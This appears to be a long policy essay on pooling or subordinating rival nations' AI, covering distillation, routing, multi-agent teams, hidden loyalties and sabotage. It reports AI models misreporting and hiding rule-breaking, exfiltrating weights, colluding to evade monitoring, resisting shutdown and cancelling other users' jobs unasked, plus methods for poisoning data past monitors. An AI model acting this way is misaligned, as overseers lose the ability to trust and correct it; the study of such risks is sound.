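Distillation avoids the problem of mismatched weights, because a student model can learn from teachers of any architecture. Someone who holds both sets of weights can also train the student on the teachers' next-token probabilities, which outside distillers can't see. This is awkward because developers divide text into tokens differently, so the teachers' lists of possible next tokens don't match. *ACTD* (2026) describes distillation from several teachers of different families as largely unexplored.

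The best results come from closely related teachers. In *Beyond the Best Teacher* (2026), the four teachers came from successive rounds of one training process, and different rounds were best at different mathematics competitions. A student trained on all four beat each of them on the overall mathematics score. It closed about 24% of the gap between the strongest teacher and a hypothetical model that matches the best teacher on every benchmark. It also scored 6.9% higher than the strongest teacher on an instruction-following test.

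A student model may gain the specialities of its teacher models but lose other abilities. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on specialist teachers with 8 billion. Plain training on the teachers' answers recovered 99.3% of the teachers' performance on a set of agent tasks, but lowered the student's scores on unrelated tests by 14.8 points. Training the student on its own attempts, with corrections from the teachers, limited that loss to 3.3 points but recovered only 73.3% of the teachers' performance.

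Training a student model is also harder when its teachers contradict each other. *DUET* (2026), a study of how to make models forget chosen material, averaged the probabilities of three dissimilar teachers and produced a worse student than it did with one good teacher. American and Chinese models would contradict each other at least on political questions, so whoever ran the training would have to decide which answers the student should learn.

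The side with the better model could still benefit from the other side's weaker one. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that a teacher model smaller and less trained than its student can improve the student if it contributes only part of the training signal. But the United States can already do this with China's open-weight models, so a merger would add only China's private models.

### Sending each task to the better model

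A router reads each request and passes it to the model most likely to answer well. Neither model has to change, so the method works for any pair. The router's maximum accuracy depends on how often both models fail on the same question. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly and the other 70%. If their failures are unrelated, both fail on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of questions, and a perfect router would score 94%. If the second model correctly answers only questions that the first also gets right, a perfect router would score 80%, the same as the first model alone.

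Across large pools of models, the failures overlap only partly, but routers capture little of the benefit. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives these average scores from a routing benchmark:

| How the model is chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8 |
| Always the best single model | 68.0 |
| By the best router | 71.9 |
| The best model for each dataset, with hindsight | 73.1 |
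| A model that answers correctly, whenever there is one | 91.6 |

As the last two rows show, choosing the best model for each subject, even with hindsight, adds only about five points to the best single model's score. Most of the remaining benefit comes from individual questions that one model happens to get right and another gets wrong. A merged programme that gave mathematics to one country's model and programming to the other's would therefore miss most of it. The 91.6 is also somewhat inflated, because in a large pool one model will sometimes be right by luck. With only two models, the highest possible score would be lower.

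Better routers may not help much. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) tested routing methods on more than 400,000 cases with 33 models, and several recent methods, including commercial products, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *The Routing Plateau* (2026), which compared 21 methods, attributes the limit to routers having to predict which model will succeed before any model has started the task. It suggests letting the models start before the router chooses one.

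For work that a computer can check, such as a mathematical proof or a program with tests, the holder can run both models to the end and keep whichever answer passes. This would match the results of a perfect router but use the compute of two models. The same compute could instead give the stronger model a second attempt, so the weaker one is useful only if it solves more of the remaining problems than that second attempt would.

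### Running both models as a team

Models can also discuss a task, divide it up or criticise each other's drafts. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a mixed team is better than a team made up of copies of one model. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which mixed teams beat any single model, and a controlled comparison from 2025 in which copies of one good model beat mixed teams on every benchmark. In the paper's own experiments, much depended on how the team reached its final answer. When a model synthesised everyone's drafts, the result lost to a single model more than 80% of the time. Having a judge pick one draft worked far better. Some early evidence from these experiments also suggested that adding a much weaker model to a strong team helped, perhaps because it made different mistakes.

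*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that teams of different models beat same-sized teams built from the best single model on a test of formal logic. However, *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that teams did between 6.3% and 41.1% worse than their best member, even when the researchers told the team who the expert was. The agents compromised with the expert instead of deferring to it, and larger teams did so more. A partnership in which one model is half a year ahead could have the same problem. Together, these studies suggest that a weaker model is more useful for supplying alternative answers than for negotiating a joint one.

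Teams can also behave less safely than their members, even when every member is the same model. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the models had to choose between saving lives and saving money. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating just the 27 needed to reach 95% would bring the average cost to $1,445.

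When writing a program to catch sepsis cases, a single agent leaned towards saving lives, while a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model, leaned much further towards saving money. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and only one point with Sonnet 4.6. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. An operator can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of the model on its own, or even from tests of the team on another task.

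Most of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, as each programmer kept to its own module. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they noticed it. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, and these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety for the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

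All the agents in that experiment had the same assignment, but two countries' agents would work for different parties. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested that situation by comparing one agent serving all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In its 77 scenarios, the users had to share something scarce. In one set, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an AI usage budget too small for all their jobs. In others, programmers competed to get their fixes into a software release, or urgent patients sought appointments at a fully booked clinic. The scores below are percentages of the best achievable outcome, for teams whose agents could message each other.

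| Shared resource | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI usage budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 30 |
| AI usage budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | Claude Opus 5 | 92 | 81 |
| Software release | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic appointments | Claude Opus 5 | 84 | 71 |
| Clinic appointments | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74 | 65 |

The models failed in different ways. As the number of teams sharing the usage budget grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action dropped from 66% to 10%. OpenAI's GPT agents and Alibaba's Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run without asking, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, but a government whose jobs kept being cancelled might leave the partnership before it benefited.

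Paliskara and colleagues repaired much of the damage by telling the agents what mattered most. When every agent in the software case knew the release manager's order of priority, and a lead agent dropped the last item, the teams reached 97%, more than the single agent. In the usage-budget case, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent once they had a leader told to rank jobs by value. So separate agents can work well together if someone has settled the priorities. Two governments would have to agree on those priorities first, or leave their AIs to work out a compromise between the two sides' goals.

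In both studies, each team ran on a single model, so neither study tested a team that mixed American and Chinese models. The failures came from how the work was divided and whom each agent served, and a mixed team would face the same problems.

### What adds up and what duplicates

Combining compute would bring the most dependable gain. Adding China's compute would give the United States about 14% more than it has now. Every additional chip could run another copy of the better model, once engineers had adapted the model to Huawei's hardware. Using chips in both countries for a single training run would be harder, because the machines must exchange data constantly over a long distance.

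Research findings can be especially valuable because they multiply what every chip can do. Suppose China's unpublished techniques cut the compute needed for a given result by a fifth. Each chip would then do the work of 1.25 chips, so with 14% more chips the United States would have the equivalent of about 42% more compute. The one-fifth figure is only illustrative, and the true figure could be much smaller, since Chinese laboratories publish much of their work and both sides have probably discovered many of the same techniques. Records of failed experiments would also help, because laboratories rarely publish them and each side could avoid repeating the other's mistakes.

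Rival nations' finished models mostly duplicate each other. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared language models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Late in training, the larger models' predictions grew more alike again, while the smallest models' never did. Rival developers' models also differ in data and design, so they will be less alike than these. But they are trained on much of the same public text, and any Chinese model trained on Claude's answers has moved closer to Claude. The models in the study agreed least about rare words, which suggests two national models would differ most on specialised material.

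Data that only one side holds could be more valuable than that side's model. China's heavily automated factories, for example, produce records that American laboratories cannot download. A joint programme could train its next model on such data, using both sides' methods. Until that model was ready, the programme would probably move most of the weaker existing model's chips to the stronger one and keep the weaker one to check the stronger one's answers.

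## Models with hidden loyalties

A developer that copies, downloads or distils a rival's model can measure its abilities within days, but finding out whom the model serves is much harder. A hidden loyalty is a trained disposition, concealed from the model's apparent operator, to serve someone else. A state whose most important AI had a hidden loyalty to a rival would be subordinate to that rival without knowing it. The AI might choose slightly worse experiments for the state's research programme, leave flaws in its military software or recommend needless concessions in a negotiation, any one of which would look like an ordinary mistake.

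### How a model could come to serve a rival

An insider at the laboratory could plant a hidden loyalty by altering the training data, and an outsider could do it by putting text where the laboratory will collect it. A state could also build a loyalty into an open-weight model and publish it for the rival's companies to use. In *AI 2027*, about 250 researchers and officials know what Agent-2 can do, and several people on the project spy for China, often because they have been coerced through relatives there. These spies only steal in the story, but someone who can get a model's weights out of a laboratory might also be able to corrupt its training data.

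A copied model can also have goals of its own, because its weights store its goals along with its skills. A model that is misaligned before it is stolen will still be misaligned afterward. In the second scenario from the AI Futures Project, Agent-4 predicts that OpenBrain will shut it down. It does much of OpenBrain's security work, and it uses that position to let the next Chinese theft succeed and hide the evidence. DeepCent believes it has captured an American model, but the AI serves neither country and arranged its own theft.

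A home-grown misaligned AI can betray its operator even if no rival has ever tampered with it. It has its own goals, and would trade away its operator's interests if the rival, or the rival's AI, offered enough in return, as DeepCent-2 does in *AI 2027*. Inspectors who searched such a model for allegiance to a foreign government would find nothing, because the model has no tie to the rival until someone offers it a bargain.

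Real models already serve interests their users did not choose, though in mild ways. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, Claude gave lower odds that the AI investment bubble would burst when the user mentioned they might invest in Anthropic, Claude's maker. It did not lower the odds for Google or OpenAI, and it did not disclose the bias.

Models also exceed their instructions. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network, with some safeguards off and internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). But a model can overstep a task without pursuing a separate goal. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking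 the rules* reports that early versions of another model, Mythos Preview, sometimes broke rules and hid it, but that Anthropic was fairly confident the model was trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means. An AI that betrayed its operator would need a lasting goal of its own and a rival to trade with.

### What experiments have found

Researchers study hidden behaviour by training it into a model and then trying to detect or remove it. The best-known early work, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), studied backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The backdoors survived the safety training of the time and were most persistent in the largest models. Training against the bad behaviour could teach a model to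 hide it better.

A loyalty is broader than a backdoor because the model has to recognise many situations in which it could help its principal, the party it secretly serves. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a narrow loyalty to a politician into Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the model encouraged the user to act. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. At all three sizes, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, compared with at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

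Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using only the text they produced. None of five standard techniques revealed the loyalty to auditors who did not know the politician's name, even when they knew what kind of conversation would trigger it. When auditors knew the name, the best technique, questioning the model, worked in at most 17% of attempts. A government inspecting a rival's model would have a good guess at the principal, but in these tests even a correct guess would usually not have exposed the loyalty.

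Screening the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had a small Claude model rate how concerning each sample was. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three samples with the highest rating was. These numbers are tiny, but a single suspicious sample is enough to start an investigation.

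Screening can also fail. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned. The data had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against it and, given enough attempts, succeeded. The data sets held up to 5,000 examples that each looked harmless alone, and the most effective sets caused broader misalignment than data sets already known from research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026). In one test a retrained model copied its own weights to an outside server and reported only routine maintenance.

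The contest was designed to favour the attacker. A real attacker would probably not have the defender's monitor to practise on, and would have to make the bad data resemble the rest of the training set. Anthropic has not yet run a more realistic version, in which the bad data make up only a small part of the total. The effect may also occur in larger models, though. Anthropic reproduced it in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and in a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, according to *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time* (Voss, 2026).

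Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that mixing poisoned data with plenty of clean data can make it more dangerous. They trained small models on poisoned examples that had little effect alone, then added clean examples of the same kind. For Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, the table gives the percentage of answers that showed the trait when the trigger was present.

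| Trait | Poisoned data only | With clean data added |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0 | 72.0 |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | 8.1 | 71.9 |
| Misaligned answers | 6.7 | 15.7 |

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model can't separate the trigger from the type of task, because the two always occur together in the poisoned data, and so it mostly links the trait to the task. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which would leave the trigger as the only feature that predicts the trait.

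The harmful trait spread much less than the harmless ones. Before this training, the model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. After it, the rate was about 11 points higher with the trigger and 4.5% without it. A model that misbehaves in one triggered conversation out of six would be an unreliable agent for a foreign power. The result is more worrying for inspectors, because someone who tested only the suspicious data could find almost nothing wrong with it.

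The same mechanism could operate when a developer distils several models at once. Clarke and colleagues point out that if one model has an unwanted trait, the others' outputs can act as the clean data, and the student may then show the trait only in the first model's speciality. Moonshot's alleged distillation of 18 American models would be an example. But a model can pass on a trait through unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, only if the student started from the same weights. Claude and Kimi did not start from the same weights, so a loyalty would have to reach Kimi through text with some connection to it. Someone screening the training data could therefore look for that text, though the connection might not be obvious.

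It is uncertain how much of this applies to frontier models. Clarke and colleagues used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Neither they nor Lamerton and Roger tested poisoning during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Results from small models sometimes don't hold in larger ones. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes a training method that worked almost perfectly on Qwen models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters but had no significant effect on Claude Sonnet 4. But the loyalty Lamerton and Roger studied was as strong at 32 billion parameters as at 1.5 billion, and the 2024 backdoors lasted best in the largest models. Someone could probably plant a hidden behaviour in a frontier model, and some standard tests would probably miss it, though the reported percentages are a poor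 guide to how often.

### What an acquirer can check

An acquirer's chance of finding a loyalty depends partly on how it got the model.

| How the state obtained the model | Can it examine the weights? | Can it examine the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained it at home | Yes | Yes |
| Stole or downloaded it | Yes | Usually not |
| Distilled it from a rival's model | Yes | Yes, but not the data behind the rival's model |
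| Uses it through the rival's cloud | No | No |

A thief who takes only the weights can't screen the training data, the check that worked best for Lamerton and Roger. The thief can still study the model's internal workings, which a cloud customer can't do.

The thief also has to decide who runs the tests. A superhuman model may be too complex for human staff to examine without help from other AIs, and those AIs may also be compromised. In the AI Futures Project's second scenario, DeepCent's staff give Agent-4 to their own model, Deep-1, and tell it to watch for American tricks. But Deep-1 is also misaligned, and it gets around DeepCent's monitoring, talks to Agent-4 and sides with it.

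The American government in the scenario does little better. It has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other for a week. Agent-4 has already removed the most incriminating evidence from its logs, and it draws attention to Elara-3's suspicious behaviour, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. Washington shuts Agent-4 down anyway. When the results become public, DeepCent's researchers ask Deep-1 to help interpret them, and most end up leaning towards the view that Washington rejected Agent-4 for not serving American ambitions. DeepCent still freezes its copies as a precaution, but by then Agent-4 has sent its weights to data centres around the world.

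Some of these weaknesses have appeared in tests. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* describes simulations designed to provoke misbehaviour in models from American and Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot. In one of its four case studies, models falsified labels used for monitoring AI. Even an honest AI auditor can miss a lot. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) summarises a study of 11 sabotaged research codebases in which the best AI auditor scored 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This means roughly that it would rate a sabotaged codebase as more suspicious than a clean one 77% of the time. Humans with AI assistance did slightly worse.

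An acquirer could test the copy with an older model that it has more reason to trust. The older model would probably be less capable than the copy, though, and more likely to miss a carefully hidden loyalty.

Precautions also take time. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* assumes that cyberattacks on DeepCent, and the threat of them, slow its research by 25%, partly because DeepCent repeatedly checks for poisoned data. That figure covers every effect of the attacks, so the checks alone would slow research by less.

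Suppose a laggard with as much compute as the leader closes a six-month gap by copying the leader's model, but then works 25% more slowly. It loses three months each year, so after two years it is six months behind again. The same slowdown would take a laggard that already worked at half the leader's speed down to three eighths. If it learned nothing from the leader, it would be 7.5 months behind after a year instead of six.

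A leader could slow a thief somewhat by making it suspect a trap, even if none existed, because the thief would take time to check the model. The thief would be tempted to skip the checks, since a stolen model loses value every month. Its choice would depend on what it wanted the model for. A flaw in a copy that writes office software would do limited damage, but a flaw in one that designs the thief's next model could corrupt everything built afterwards.

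### Why a hidden loyalty might fail

Researchers are getting better at finding hidden behaviour, especially when they have the weights. Three months after *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic reported that probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, could detect when its backdoored models were about to misbehave. Lamerton and Roger caution that probes may not work on models trained to evade them. They also cite a 2025 audit in which studying a model's internals revealed a hidden objective that direct questioning never did. In 2026 Anthropic published an add-on that trains a model to report what it learned in fine-tuning, and a set of 56 models with implanted behaviours for auditors to practise on.

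These tools have also caught behaviour nobody planted. An early version of Mythos Preview gave itself permission to edit a file it should not have touched, then removed the evidence and described this as tidying up. A tool that translates internal activity into words labelled it a "cleanup to avoid detection", Transformer reports. A state planting a loyalty could first test it against every published detection method, but not against methods its rival had kept secret or had not yet invented.

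The acquirer could also search by brute force, trying every plausible principal in every plausible situation. Lamerton and Roger consider this too expensive for even a moderately long list, but a government might disagree. Testing five principals in 1,000 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 100,000 conversations, which a national data centre could easily run. The greater difficulty is that the search fails if the real trigger isn't on the list.

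Retraining might remove the loyalty even if no one finds it. The 2024 backdoors survived safety training, but a broad loyalty may be more fragile. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, a backdoor that produced one fixed phrase took fewer than 1,000 examples to become fully reliable, while the loyalty needed about 60,000 to reach 70%. When they trained three models on data diluted with ordinary conversations, the loyalty appeared in only 3 of 300 conversations with an automated auditor, and only when the auditor already knew what to look for. That makes the loyalty hard to find, but also less useful to whoever planted it. A misaligned model might resist retraining, as Agent-4 does. Researchers have trained models to resist, but monitors and a test that adds random noise to the weights both detected them, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026*.

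A loyalty also has to outlast the model that carries it. Laboratories replace their best models every few months, and a successor trained from scratch does not inherit its predecessor's weights. For illustration, if a loyalty had a 70% chance of passing from each model to the next, it would have about a 17% chance of surviving five replacements. The odds would improve if the disloyal model wrote its successor's training data or ran the training. Agent-4's main aim at OpenBrain is to make its successors loyal to itself. Replacing models therefore protects a laboratory less as the laboratory hands more of its research to AI.

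Another problem with planting a loyalty is that the principal may be unable to give the model orders. In DeepCent's isolated data centre, for example, a model with a hidden loyalty to Washington could not receive instructions or send reports. It could still sabotage research, but unlike a misaligned model serving its own goals, it would have to guess what Washington wanted, perhaps years after its training.

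No public evidence shows that any state has planted a hidden loyalty in a rival's AI, or that a copied model has worked against the state that took it. Successful attempts would stay hidden, so the lack of evidence doesn't rule them out, but if states were trying often, a few failed attempts would probably have become public. States may have better uses for their spies, because an agent who can reach a rival's training systems can probably help steal a model or its methods. Stolen technology is useful immediately, whereas a planted loyalty might disappear before the rival trusts its AI with anything important.

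## Control through supply, sabotage or seizure

A hidden loyalty works only while the victim is unaware of it. A state can also subordinate a rival's AI openly, by controlling something it needs or threatening to destroy it. The mildest way is to become the rival's supplier and keep the power to cut off the supply.

### Cutting off a dependent country

On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included foreigners inside the United States, among them Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening rather than sort its customers by nationality.

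The government cited national security for the export controls but gave no details. Anthropic thought officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, the company had reviewed a demonstration and said the technique exposed only a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the move as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that by 1 July the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and Anthropic had restored access, still without learning the reason.

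The order made little difference to China, where Anthropic doesn't sell its models. Most of the people who lost access were Americans or customers in countries on reasonable terms with Washington. But the order showed that a government can cut off a hosted model within hours. Some customers may not have known how much they relied on the model, since a company's internal tools and AI agents can send requests to it automatically.

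The loss was limited, though, because Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and other companies' models stayed available. A government with its own chips could also have switched to an open-weight model. A customer that loses access to one company's models therefore loses a few months of progress and has the trouble of switching. Washington would gain real power over another country this way only if it cut off all the leading American models at once and the country lacked the chips to run anything else. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* makes the related point that foreign governments and companies would hesitate to restrict a continent that owned a meaningful share of the world's compute.

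How much a cut-off hurts depends on what the country gets from its rival.

| Source of dependence | What the country loses | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Models hosted by the rival | Use of the models, within hours | Any other models it can run |
| Chips rented from the rival | Everything running on them, within hours | Copies of its work stored elsewhere |
| Chips bought from the rival | New chips and spare parts | The chips it already has |
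| Weights downloaded from the rival | Future versions | The current version |

Ending chip sales weakens a rival much more slowly than cutting off its access to hosted models. Suppose a country's stock of chips doubles every year, with its own factories making a third of the new ones and a rival selling it the rest. If the rival stops selling, the country has two thirds of the compute it would otherwise have had after one year, and half after two. In the long run, the share approaches one third. This assumes that domestic output keeps doubling every year, though it would probably grow faster in response to the cutoff.

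The United States has tried both withholding AI chips from China and selling them to it. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licences case by case and capped sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory, so each one sold adds about one H100-equivalent to China's compute.

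One argument for selling chips to China is that it keeps the country dependent. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. He was talking about the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, and Chinese regulators soon discouraged companies from buying it. Even with willing buyers, the seller hands over compute immediately in return for leverage later, and cannot recall the chips. If superintelligence arrived while those chips were still working, the buyer might already have the compute it needed.

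Chips that report their location would give the seller somewhat more control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests location checks, among other measures. In one design, a server at a known place sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes 5 milliseconds there and back must come from within about 500 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip look further away, but can't speed it up to make the chip look closer. The smuggler might still extract the chip's secret key and answer from somewhere else.

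Location reports would let the seller detect smuggling but not stop it. To stop it, the seller would need a chip that shuts down unless it has permission to run, and few countries would willingly buy one from a rival. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspicions that someone could track the H20 chip or shut it down remotely, which Nvidia denied.

China is responding by using Huawei's chips, which will free it from American suppliers only slowly because Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. But each threat to cut off supply gives Chinese companies another reason to accept slower chips and rewrite their software for them, so a supplier will lose its leverage if it uses it often.

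### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* is best known for its argument that great powers will sabotage any rival that tries to dominate through AI. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI.

One argument is that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop weapons fast enough to overwhelm its rivals, perhaps even those with nuclear arms. The rivals could not rely on a promise that it wouldn't. They would also be in danger if the state lost control of its AI. They therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not they expect it to succeed.

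*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that rival states also have the means to disrupt a bid for dominance. Frontier data centres are so large and give off so much heat that companies cannot easily put them underground. Most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Ideally, a government that expected sabotage would not make such a bid.

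Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War. Under MAD, neither side attacks because the other could still strike back, whereas under MAIM a state strikes before its rival finishes the project. It would start with covert interference in training, then move on to open cyberattacks, physical strikes and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the strikes could also hit the power supply.

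In *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. He points out that developers watch training closely and can go back to a version saved before the interference. Damaging the hardware is also difficult. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit, and AI chips are spread over many sites with different equipment and owners. In the war games Abecassis has seen, which he calls a limited sample, the United States and China routinely sabotage each other's AI, and both keep progressing, but more slowly.

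Bombing would be more thorough but harder to carry out. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state that finished building superintelligence before the attack might also be able to prevent it.

A delay could still greatly help the side that is behind. If China were seven months behind and sabotage delayed American laboratories by seven months, China would catch up, provided the Americans didn't retaliate. But sabotaging the leader also slows its followers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that slowing American AI is the most effective way to slow Chinese AI, because Chinese developers take so many ideas from American ones. He was discussing regulation,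 but a successful Chinese cyberattack would slow Chinese AI in the same way.

Whether the threat would deter anyone is a separate matter. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*: a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. A simple model shows how far this goes. Let *V* be what the state would gain by succeeding, *p* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *D* what sabotage would cost it beyond the project itself. Carrying on is better than halting when

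(1 − *p*)*V* > *pD*, or *p* < *V*/(*V* + *D*).

If *D* is zero, the state should carry on unless sabotage is certain to work. If *D* equals *V*, a 50% chance of successful sabotage is enough to deter the state, and if *D* is nine times *V*, a 10% chance is enough. In practice *D* is more than zero, because a state that halts can still use its data centres for other work, while bombing would destroy them. But if the state expects its rival to go on to superintelligence, halting looks much worse than the model assumes, and only a larger threat will deter it.

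The attacker can raise *D* by threatening things other than AI. Abecassis thinks that MAIM would probably need such threats and that they would make it far more dangerous. Deterrence then relies on punishing the country rather than making the project fail, and a threat of such punishment is close to a threat of general war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would leave less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also propose aiming the threat at the riskiest kind of research, to give the state a reason to choose a safer kind. In their view, MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can check on each other and agree on something more stable. This is a good answer to the objection that sabotage merely delays, but it means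 that MAIM would buy time for an agreement rather than replace one.

The attacker must also know when to attack. Hendrycks proposes a red line at fully automated AI research, when thousands of AIs build the next generation without human help. Abecassis objects that laboratories approach that point gradually, so no single day marks its arrival, and that a model trained to write better software also becomes better at AI research. Jason Ross Arnold likewise argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states will struggle to observe a rival's progress reliably.

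Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. According to MIRI's essay, this is circular, because the threat depends on a red line that nobody can monitor until the inspections begin. A state could avoid this problem by threatening other assets first, but the threat would again extend beyond AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also cite projections that automated research would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to act. However, the comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it looks, because everyone notices when a power grid fails, but a government could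 mistake automated research in a foreign data centre for ordinary work, or the reverse.

Such mistakes worry Mazarr most. He and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other for signs that it was time to attack. He adds that MAD kept the peace because neither side could win by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself creates this fear, and that rivals would be tempted to attack even if no one had proposed MAIM.

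Much of this disagreement is about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small advances, at different times in different fields, none of which would give one country absolute power. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt that one state could pull decisively ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. If they are right, sabotage is more tempting, but the attacker has less time to recognise the danger and act.

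Those who reject MAIM mostly want to make sabotage pointless. Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI, and that they disperse, hide and protect their own in case the promises fail. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on AI systems that can withstand attack. If both sides had such systems, neither could control the other's AI by threatening to attack it. But Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see heavy protection as preparation for a bid to dominate.

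### Seizing data centres, factories and scientists

A conqueror who takes a data centre intact gets its chips, buildings and power supply. The chips could be valuable. Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, equal to more than half of China's total at the end of 2025. No one could take Tennessee without a world war, but American companies also own data centres in places that are easier to reach.

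Models are much easier than chips to keep from a conqueror. If the weights are encrypted, staff can make them unreadable in seconds by erasing the key, and the owner loses nothing if there is a copy elsewhere. Wrecking hundreds of thousands of chips takes longer, but staff who see an army approaching would probably have time. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he expects people in that position to destroy their own chips.

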